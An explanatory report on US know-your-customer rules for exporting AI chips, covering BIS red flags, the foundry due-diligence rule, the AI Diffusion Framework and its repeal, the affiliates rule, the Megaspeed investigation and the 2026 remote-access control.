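# US executive branch know-your-customer rules for AI chips, from Biden to Trump

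## What must a chip seller find out about its customer?

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips since October 2022, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR specify which goods need a government licence before they leave the country, or before someone abroad passes them on.

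AI chips are small, expensive and easy to resell, so a licence rule does little unless somebody finds out who is really buying. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is meant to establish who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. BIS leaves most of this work to sellers. The Biden and Trump administrations have differed over how much checking to demand, and from whom, but both built on the same legal groundwork, some of which dates from the 1990s.

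### When a chip needs a licence

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, at whichever precision gives the highest result. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. Nvidia's H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same at that precision. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 15,840. A news explainer, *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, gives the same two totals.

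The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H200 at almost ten times the control threshold. That ratio fits the lowest threshold, 1,600, which applies only to chips that also have high performance per square millimetre of silicon. Chips at 4,800 or above are controlled whatever their density. The H20 is above 1,600 but has low density, and Nvidia designed it to stay outside the controls.

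A seller must first check where a chip above the threshold is going. BIS requires a licence for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some exceptions for close partners. D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Since November 19, 2026, the requirement has also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS added these countries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) because of the risk that chips sent there would be diverted.

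The seller also needs to know where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 17, 2023, a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a licence wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai faces the same requirement as its parent. Exporters were unsure for a while whether this still held, because the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 had moved the requirement to another part of the EAR, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework. BIS has since confirmed that the requirement stands, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

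Finally, "catch-all" controls apply when the seller knows that the item will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Their scope depends on what "knows" means.

### Knowledge, red flags and penalties

Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about, according to the definition quoted by the law firm MassPoint. BIS may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. A seller who strongly suspects that servers are bound for Shenzhen and deliberately doesn't ask therefore has knowledge in the legal sense.

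BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance that dates back to 1996, explains how a company should act under this standard. If nothing looks odd, the seller may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, meaning a sign that the sale may break the rules, the seller must inquire into the end use, the end user and the final destination, then reassess all the information in light of the answers. If the answers explain the flag, the sale can go ahead. If they do not, the seller should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, normally in a licence application, and wait.

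BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind". A firm may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will end up. What one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge, so it is no defence that an employee's worried email never reached the compliance department. BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor in enforcement.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $300,000, which rises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an order of AI servers, twice the transaction value will nearly always be greater. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which might be worse than the fine for a chipmaker with customers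 abroad.

For years the red flags were generic, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers or a freight forwarder appearing as the final destination. BIS added five in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, its revision of the chip controls. One applies when a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, receives an order for a Chinese company's chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that BIS added another eight in December 2024. Some of these are useful to anyone selling AI hardware. It is now a red flag if a new customer shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List (foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence), or if a distributor places an order and the ultimate user is unclear.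 Most of the additions, though, deal with chipmaking equipment and factories, so they gave a seller of finished AI servers little guidance.

### The May 2025 guidance

BIS filled that gap on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven red flags that are specific to AI chips:

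1. The customer never received advanced chips before October 2022.
2. It did receive them before then, but its orders have risen sharply since.
3. Its only address is residential, and the quantity is too large for personal use.
4. It has little or no presence online, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
5. The installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.
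6. The consignee is in a business, such as freight forwarding or a mail centre, that has no use for so many chips.
7. The customer shares an address, or nearly so, with a party on a US government restricted list.
8. The end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company.
9. The purchaser's address is in a country that requires a licence.
10. The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
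11. A customer that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users have their headquarters outside China.

Read literally, the first two red flags apply to nearly every buyer, American or foreign. A company that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 raises the first, and one that bought some then and many more later raises the second. The exception is a company whose orders have stayed flat since 2022, which is rare in the AI boom. Under BIS's old default, a seller could take a customer's word. Because a red flag creates the duty to inquire, BIS came close to reversing that default without amending the EAR.

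BIS recommends checks on new customers and on cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, a list of mostly US allies. The seller should check when the customer was incorporated and whether the order fits its line of business, and trace its ownership to the ultimate parent. The seller should also tell the customer in advance that the chips fall under US rules, and obtain a signed certification that names the end user and the end use. BIS suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business licence, and says unwillingness to attest may itself be a red flag.

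The seller should look more closely at data centres, requesting a written attestation that the end user has permission to operate at the site and that the site can run the servers. BIS calls it best practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor. Sites with 10 megawatts or more of capacity for such servers merit extra scrutiny, because they could supply enough computing power to train AI models for companies in countries of concern. Ten megawatts can run roughly a thousand eight-chip H200 servers, not counting the power needed for cooling.

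The guidance is not a regulation, so a seller that never visits a data centre has not broken a rule for that alone. The guidance matters because of the knowledge standard. Once BIS has published a sign of diversion, a company that saw the sign and shipped anyway will struggle to claim ignorance. BIS can also cite skipped checks as evidence of disregard or, if the company avoided them on purpose, as an aggravating factor. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that BIS in effect confers its own knowledge on industry in a related document, issued the same day, on Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interprets the package as preparation for cases that rest on probability rather than proof of certainty.

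### An invented sale

In a hypothetical case from early 2026, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, incorporated in 2024, asks an American manufacturer for 200 servers with eight H200s each. The reseller has a one-page website and a virtual office, and it says the machines are for "regional cloud clients". Malaysia is not yet on the licence list, so the destination alone is no obstacle.

The reseller raises several red flags. It has no purchases from before October 2022, almost no online presence, a virtual office as its address and no installation site. The case also matches two flags on BIS's older list, because the firm has little business background and a distributor is ordering for users it has not named.

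The manufacturer now has to ask who owns the reseller, up to the ultimate parent, who the clients are, and where they are headquartered. It also has to ask which building the servers will run in, and whether the building's operator will confirm in writing that it can supply the roughly two megawatts they need. If the clients rent out computing power, the manufacturer has to ask who will be using it.

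If the reseller names a Malaysian cloud company with Malaysian owners, the data centre confirms the order and an auditor finds the racks ready, the manufacturer may ship, because the answers explain the red flags. If the cloud company's parent turns out to be in Shenzhen, the manufacturer must not ship until it has a licence. If the reseller says its client list is confidential, the red flags remain unexplained even though nothing proves diversion, and the manufacturer should refuse the order or take it to BIS. If it ships anyway and the servers are later found in China, the unanswered questions become evidence that the manufacturer was aware of a high probability of diversion.

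From November 19, 2026, the same order would need a licence from the start, because Malaysia is one of the five added countries. Chips destined for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements.

### Who owns the buyer

The headquarters test depends on where the company at the top of the ownership chain is based. A separate question is whether an Entity List restriction on one company extends to the firms it owns. Treasury Department sanctions cover any company that sanctioned parties own by half or more, but, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* points out, BIS's lists historically did not work this way. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it.

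BIS changed this on September 29, 2025 with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and may change after public comment. According to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), this "Affiliates Rule" extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. If one listed firm holds 30 percent of a company and another holds 20, the company falls under the rule. BIS also added an unusually strong red flag, under which a seller that knows of a listed owner has an affirmative duty to determine the percentage owned. If the seller cannot, it must obtain any licence that the owner's listing would require, unless an exception applies.

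The rule had been in effect for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. BIS later extended the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the continuing truce. For now, the list-based restrictions apply only to the companies and addresses on the lists.

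For advanced AI chips, the suspension probably weakens the controls less than it seems to, because a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence under the headquarters test anyway. That test does not cover a company with several listed minority shareholders and no Chinese parent, or one with a listed owner based outside the D:5 countries. A seller that traces ownership only as far as the ultimate parent could miss both.

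### Renting instead of buying

All these checks concern a chip's movement or a change in who uses it. But a company can also rent computing power over the internet, which is known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the EAR do not cover supplying computing capacity this way, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the related reasoning for hosted software: if a foreign user works with a program on an American server but cannot download it and receives no code or controlled technology, no export has taken place. As a result, a Chinese company could rent thousands of H200s in a third country, even though it needed a licence to buy one.

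BIS narrowed that position on May 13, 2025. In a policy statement issued alongside the diversion guidance and presented as an update to the earlier opinions, BIS (2025) listed three activities that may need a licence. The first is selling chips to a cloud provider that the seller knows will train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The second is transferring chips for the same purpose when they are already abroad. The third is a "U.S. person" providing any support or service that assists such training.

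The licence requirement applies only when a supplier knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer does not meet that test, and a cloud provider will seldom know what a customer's model is ultimately for. However, BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for training models for those military uses, even if the company has broken no rule.

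The attestation that BIS recommends is broader than the legal test. BIS suggests that sellers have cloud providers attest that they are not giving access for training on behalf of any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, whatever the model is for. A provider with lawful Chinese customers could not honestly sign this. Its supplier would have to resolve a red flag over business that the EAR still allowed, and some suppliers may have found it simpler to sell to someone else. BIS did not make large-scale rental of this kind a licensing matter in its own right until its November 2026 rule.

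## What customer checks did the Biden administration write?

The Biden administration first tried to find out who was renting American servers in January 2024, when BIS proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Renting out computing power is not an export under the EAR, so the proposal relied on the president's emergency powers. A year later, in the administration's last full week, BIS issued two rules under the EAR. One required foundries to check the companies whose chips they manufacture. The other, the AI Diffusion Framework, would have covered large sales of AI chips almost everywhere. Only the foundry rule ended up binding companies in practice.

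### The cloud proposal

The cloud proposal began with Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on the foreign customers of American IaaS providers. According to JD Supra, BIS was concerned that foreign hackers were using American cloud services to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure. A foreign attack run through a rented American server looks like domestic traffic, and the attacker can abandon the account before investigators learn who paid for it.

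BIS asked for public comment in September 2021 and says those comments shaped its draft (BIS, 2024). By the time the draft appeared, it had a second purpose, because President Biden's order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), had told Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. National Law Review (2024) traces the proposal to both orders.

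BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required each American provider to run a Customer Identification Program. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition of a provider covers anyone who rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choosing. When a customer opened an account, even for a free trial, the provider would first establish whether the customer or any of its beneficial owners was foreign. If so, it would collect and verify details such as name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses.

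The duties extended to foreign resellers, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. The American provider would have to make sure that its resellers also checked customers' identities, and stop dealing with those that did not. Otherwise a customer could avoid the check by renting the same American servers through a reseller in another country.

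Providers would keep the customer records themselves and certify their programmes to Commerce every year. They would report a foreign customer only if the deal could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but the proposal left the technical definition to the Commerce Secretary. Morrison Foerster warned that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose. The Secretary could also restrict or prohibit access to American cloud services.

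The main objection is to the identity checks. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so Americans would be questioned too. Small customers could move to a European or Asian provider that asks for less information. The checks would also harm civil liberties, since a dissident who rents a server abroad to stay out of a government's reach would have to leave a name and a payment trail. BIS responded by offering to exempt providers that ran an approved programme for deterring abuse, which would have helped large companies with security teams more than small hosting firms. The reports on AI training are easier to defend, because very few customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model and a provider already knows a good deal about those who do.

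Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and BIS issued no final rule before Biden left office. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still have a legal basis. The proposal appears to have been dormant since then and is not binding.

### Why BIS stopped trusting chip designers

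The foundry rule followed a discovery in October 2024. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, examined Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 US rules had stopped TSMC from making such chips for it. TSMC informed the Commerce Department and cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies.

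One weakness of the red-flag system is that a foundry such as TSMC may not know what the finished chip can do. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists several reasons. The October 2023 red flag applied only to chips with more than 50 billion transistors, but chips with fewer can also exceed the performance threshold. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, which is also hard to interpret.

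BIS therefore based its rule on features a foundry can measure. From January 31, 2025, a foundry or packaging company had to presume that a logic chip was a restricted AI chip for data centres if it was made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or a later one, or used non-planar transistors. A customer's assurance that the chip was something else was no longer enough, which reversed the EAR's usual default of trusting the customer.

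The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorised", and supplies a datasheet or other attestation showing that the chip falls below the performance thresholds.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

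For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors depend on, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Read literally, the rule has no higher limit for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.

The approved list started with 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and 24 packaging companies, all vetted by BIS and other agencies. Authorised designers faced a lighter test. Until April 13, 2026, a company qualified as one if it was headquartered in Taiwan or a Country Group A:1 or A:5 country (mostly US allies), had no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agreed to give the foundry information for BIS.

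The foundry must fill in a KYC vetting form for each authorised designer, covering the company's legitimacy, its presence on US screening lists, and the location of its parents, subsidiaries and owners. The foundry must also state whether the order is too large for the company, whether the customer is paying above the market price, and whether money is coming from an unrelated party in a third country. An unresolved "yes" is a red flag. Every quarter the foundry sends BIS the form, with the names and quantities of the restricted or presumed-restricted chips it sold to that designer. The first reports were due on May 31, 2025.

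### One order at the foundry

Suppose in the rule's first year a designer in Singapore asks a Taiwanese foundry for a 7-nanometre chip, which it describes as a video processor. The presumption applies because of the manufacturing process. The designer is not on the approved list, and Singapore is in neither of the two country groups, so a datasheet will not overcome the presumption.

The foundry can still count transistors, and BIS allows it to do so by multiplying the transistor density of the manufacturing process by the die area. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 400-square-millimetre die has 36 billion, too many to overcome the presumption. This method tends to overstate the count because it assumes the whole die is filled as densely as possible. In close cases, the foundry may estimate the count from the design file if its contract allows. If that estimate is 28 billion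 and the foundry packages the chip in Taiwan, it overcomes the presumption.

If the designer wants two of these dies in one package, the total is 56 billion transistors and the presumption stands. It also stands if the designer wants bare dies sent to a packaging company that BIS has not approved, because nobody BIS trusts will see the finished product. In either case, the foundry must treat the order as one for AI chips. As written, the rule required a licence for such chips to every destination, but this worldwide reach depended on the AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS later declined to enforce.

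A German designer with the same chip would have had an easier time, because it could have supplied a datasheet and the foundry would have completed the form and reported the sale. After April 13, 2026, the designer would also have had to apply for approved status. Its authorised status would have ended 180 days after it applied, so a company that applied on April 14 would have had until October 11 to win approval. BIS tightened the rule further in 2026.

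The rule can be criticised as too broad, since chips for phones and network equipment are made with the same processes as AI chips. BIS anticipated this criticism, saying that designers in Taiwan and the two country groups account for the "vast majority" of foundries' revenue and that most of them could continue without a licence. The burden falls on young companies elsewhere, which have to qualify for a list that included their largest competitors from the first day.

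The rules also left a gap, because until April 2026 a front company in an allied country could become an authorised designer without any government vetting. If it hid its Chinese backers well enough to get through the foundry's form, BIS would receive a quarterly report about it and might notice nothing wrong. Sophgo could not have used this route, because it is Chinese, but its successors could have. The April 2026 deadline makes sense as a way to close the gap without stopping production in the meantime.

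### Access in exchange for vetting

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. BIS also argued that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks, and that exporting the means to train them, even to allies, raised the risk of theft or diversion. But it accepted that other countries needed AI chips and that American companies needed data centres abroad to keep their lead. BIS therefore required a licence worldwide but relaxed the requirement for buyers it had reason to trust.

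The Framework divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence for use in these countries, if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- Macau and the D:5 countries, including China and Russia, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial.
- Everyone else. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries facing caps at about 120.

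In the last group, what a buyer had to disclose depended on how much computing power it wanted. BIS set the limits in TPP, and dividing them by 15,840, the H200's TPP, shows roughly how many H200s each limit equals.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H200s | What BIS required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | A signed certification from the buyer |
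| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | A licence application with a purchase order |
| The same, with assurances from the buyer's government | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | A government commitment to protect the chips |
| Nationally validated data-centre company, per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Full vetting of the company and its data centres |

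Perkins Coie likewise equates the basic country cap with about 50,000 high-end chips. The Kuala Lumpur reseller's order of 1,600 H200s totals 25.3 million TPP, just under the limit for the small-order exception. But BIS did not allow that exception for sales through distributors. The cloud company that intended to use the chips would have had to buy them directly and certify that it had not used up its allowance with other sellers. The seller would have had to notify BIS before shipping. The exception therefore dealt with the order's main problem, the unnamed end user, without requiring anyone to interpret a red flag.

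A company that wanted tens of thousands of chips in one country could apply to become a National Validated End User. The regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, required the applicant to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it. The company also had to update its list of current customers every six months, along with an inventory of its chips. It had to be free of ties to military and intelligence bodies of concern, report most Chinese investments above small amounts, and show that it did not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment.

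An applicant for validation had to describe how it could verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. BIS also required precautions against tampering, windowless server rooms, and either a permanent guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Validation required an arrangement between the applicant's government and the United States as well.

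Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could apply for a broader status, Universal Validated End User, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside these countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

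In effect, BIS was offering computing power in return for information. Under the ordinary red-flag system, a buyer that answers every question gets the chips it ordered, and a buyer that refuses may find a less careful seller. The Framework would have let a transparent company with strong security in the middle group buy over six times its whole country's basic allowance. That gave honest buyers a reason to volunteer facts that a seller would have struggled to get, and it let BIS see where the chips were.

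### The red flag for training models

The Framework also dealt with server rental, by controlling the export of model weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. BIS introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced unpublished AI models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending weights abroad is an export, even though renting a server may not be.

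Under a new red flag, a cloud provider that helped train such a model for a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and the 18 partners had to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to get one. BIS was thinking particularly of American subsidiaries of foreign companies. A provider that ignored the red flag risked aiding and abetting a violation.

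Buyers in the partner countries also had to certify that they would get permission before renting the chips to companies from outside the group to train models of this size. Validated data centres faced a similar restriction, but could still let foreign customers use finished models.

The threshold of 10^26 operations was high in January 2025, but a single country's chip allowance was enough to reach it. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 50,000 H200s would need about two months to perform that many operations. If one company had obtained the whole allowance, the country cap alone could not have kept models trained with that much computing out of the middle group. BIS was also relying on the likelihood that several buyers would share the allowance and that frontier models would keep advancing.

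### The dispute over the Framework

On the day the Framework appeared, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, said it would damage American competitiveness without improving security, and that it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. The point about gaming PCs was weak, because BIS had extended a licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres to every destination except Macau and the D:5 countries, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. The competitive argument was more serious, since a country that could not buy enough Nvidia chips would have had a reason to help Huawei improve its chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, objected that BIS had rushed out such a large change without proper consultation, days before a new president took office.

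Allied governments objected to the groups. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, which left Poland, Greece and Portugal under the same basic cap as countries with no security ties to Washington. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that selling AI chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* mocked giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allowance and predicted a "compliance nightmare". BIS had a partial answer, because validated companies' chips did not count against the country cap and a country could have several such companies. India could have received far more than 50,000 chips, but only after reaching an arrangement with the United States and putting its companies through the vetting.

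Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the Trump administration to keep the security conditions for data centres and drop the numerical caps. Anthropic, the AI developer, wanted stricter treatment of small orders, because smugglers could stay below the limit of about 1,700 chips. Much of the dispute was about quantities. Evidence that Chinese subsidiaries buy chips in third countries is a good reason to find out who a buyer is, but it does little to justify limiting how many chips an honest Polish company can have. To justify that limit, BIS needed its other argument, that the largest training clusters should stay in the United States and a few trusted countries. That was the argument excluded governments were least likely to accept.

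BIS never got to test either argument because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Framework.

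## What replaced the AI Diffusion Framework?

BIS ended the Framework in two steps. On May 13, 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the Framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. BIS promised a replacement but gave few details. An announcement cannot amend a regulation, so the Framework's text stayed in the EAR until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed most of it in an interim final rule.

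The worldwide licence requirement and the country caps that rationed those licences are gone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists several licence exceptions and the control on model weights as also deleted. Without that control, cloud providers have no reason to ask foreign customers whether they will export the weights of a model they train.

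BIS kept two parts of the framework. One is a licence exception for chips that companies send abroad for manufacturing. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to chips made abroad with American technology. BIS needs that reach for its new controls because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States.

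### Did Chinese subsidiaries still need a licence?

Between the two steps, exporters had to work out from a press release which parts of the regulation still applied. The hardest case was a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, because the Framework had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into the same section of the EAR as its worldwide licence requirement. Exporters could reasonably ask whether BIS had stopped enforcing both.

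BIS answered on Sunday, May 31, 2026, with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance explains that the headquarters requirement predates the Framework, so the promise not to enforce the Framework never covered it. It also refers companies to the voluntary self-disclosure procedure, which suggests BIS thought some of them might have violations to report.

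Sources disagree about whether there had been a gap. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the administration left one open for a year, and that it is unclear how many chips went through. Some evidence supports BIS's position that there was no gap. The red flags it published on the day of the May 2025 announcement included a seller's inability to establish whether a customer had a Chinese parent. In a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), BIS said it was maintaining a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies located elsewhere. That policy would have had little purpose if those companies needed no licence.

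The May 2026 guidance lets bona fide data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* applies this to data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. The reassurance suggests BIS was not sure that there were no such data centres. The licence requirement probably never lapsed in law, but for a year companies had some reason to think BIS would not enforce it. Since BIS relies on sellers to check their customers, that belief could have been enough for chips to be exported without a required licence.

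### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this account of their investigation:

- **2024:** Commerce opened an inquiry into possible export violations after noticing suspicious activity.
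- **May 2025:** Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive.
- **After the inspection:** the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore's government has confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

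The claim that Megaspeed diverted chips to China remains an allegation. There were no public charges or court filings as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The tracker also summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) describes Commerce's pause as routine, since agencies often pause their own work when prosecutors take over.

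The dispute has reached the cabinet and Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that November. The senior Democrats on the House Ways and Means and Senate Finance committees then opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

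The case is not encouraging as a test of customer checks. Nvidia stopped selling only after the government had asked for its records, according to the official timeline, which does not show what Nvidia's own checks had found. Nvidia may have had a warning earlier. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had sought records about Megaspeed in late 2024. A government inquiry is a better reason than a sparse website to scrutinize a customer, though it does not prove diversion.

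The case also involves moving restricted servers to China without a licence, which is illegal, and keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese companies, which was mostly legal at the time. An inspector who finds every server in Malaysia has ruled out diversion, but a Chinese company may still be training its models on them.

### The remote-access rule

In mid-November 2026, within days of Huang's resignation, BIS released a regulation to address the rental problem. Oddly, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

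The government argues that Chinese companies should not be able to freely rent chips they need a licence to buy. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old one and says rented chips can train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Many members of Congress agreed that this was a loophole, and the House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

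BIS added § 744.24 to the EAR without waiting for that bill. The new section controls chips according to what the buyer will do with them, and does not declare renting to be an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or their subsidiaries, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. The EAR's usual definition of knowledge applies.

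The data centre can be in any foreign country. The rule is aimed at data centres in places like Malaysia or Chile that have Chinese customers. The summary of one press report, Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), wrongly puts the data centres in arms-embargoed nations. Chips going to those countries already needed a licence.

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H200s at 15,840 TPP each, or roughly 95 eight-chip servers, which is a small cluster by current standards. At 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the Framework's threshold for an advanced model. BIS has set the limit far below what a company would need to train a frontier model from scratch. A cluster of this size is still useful for running or adapting a finished model, and a low limit makes it harder to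 assemble a large cluster from many small rentals.

Suppose a Chilean company buys 1,600 H200s and plans to rent 600 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The 600 chips come to 9.5 million TPP, so the seller needs no licence under § 744.24. A year later the subsidiary asks for 300 more, which would bring the total to 14.3 million. The Chilean company must obtain a licence before it agrees, even though the original sale was lawful. Under the EAR, a change in an item's use within a foreign country can count as a transfer, and Morrison Foerster point out that the new control applies to such changes even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

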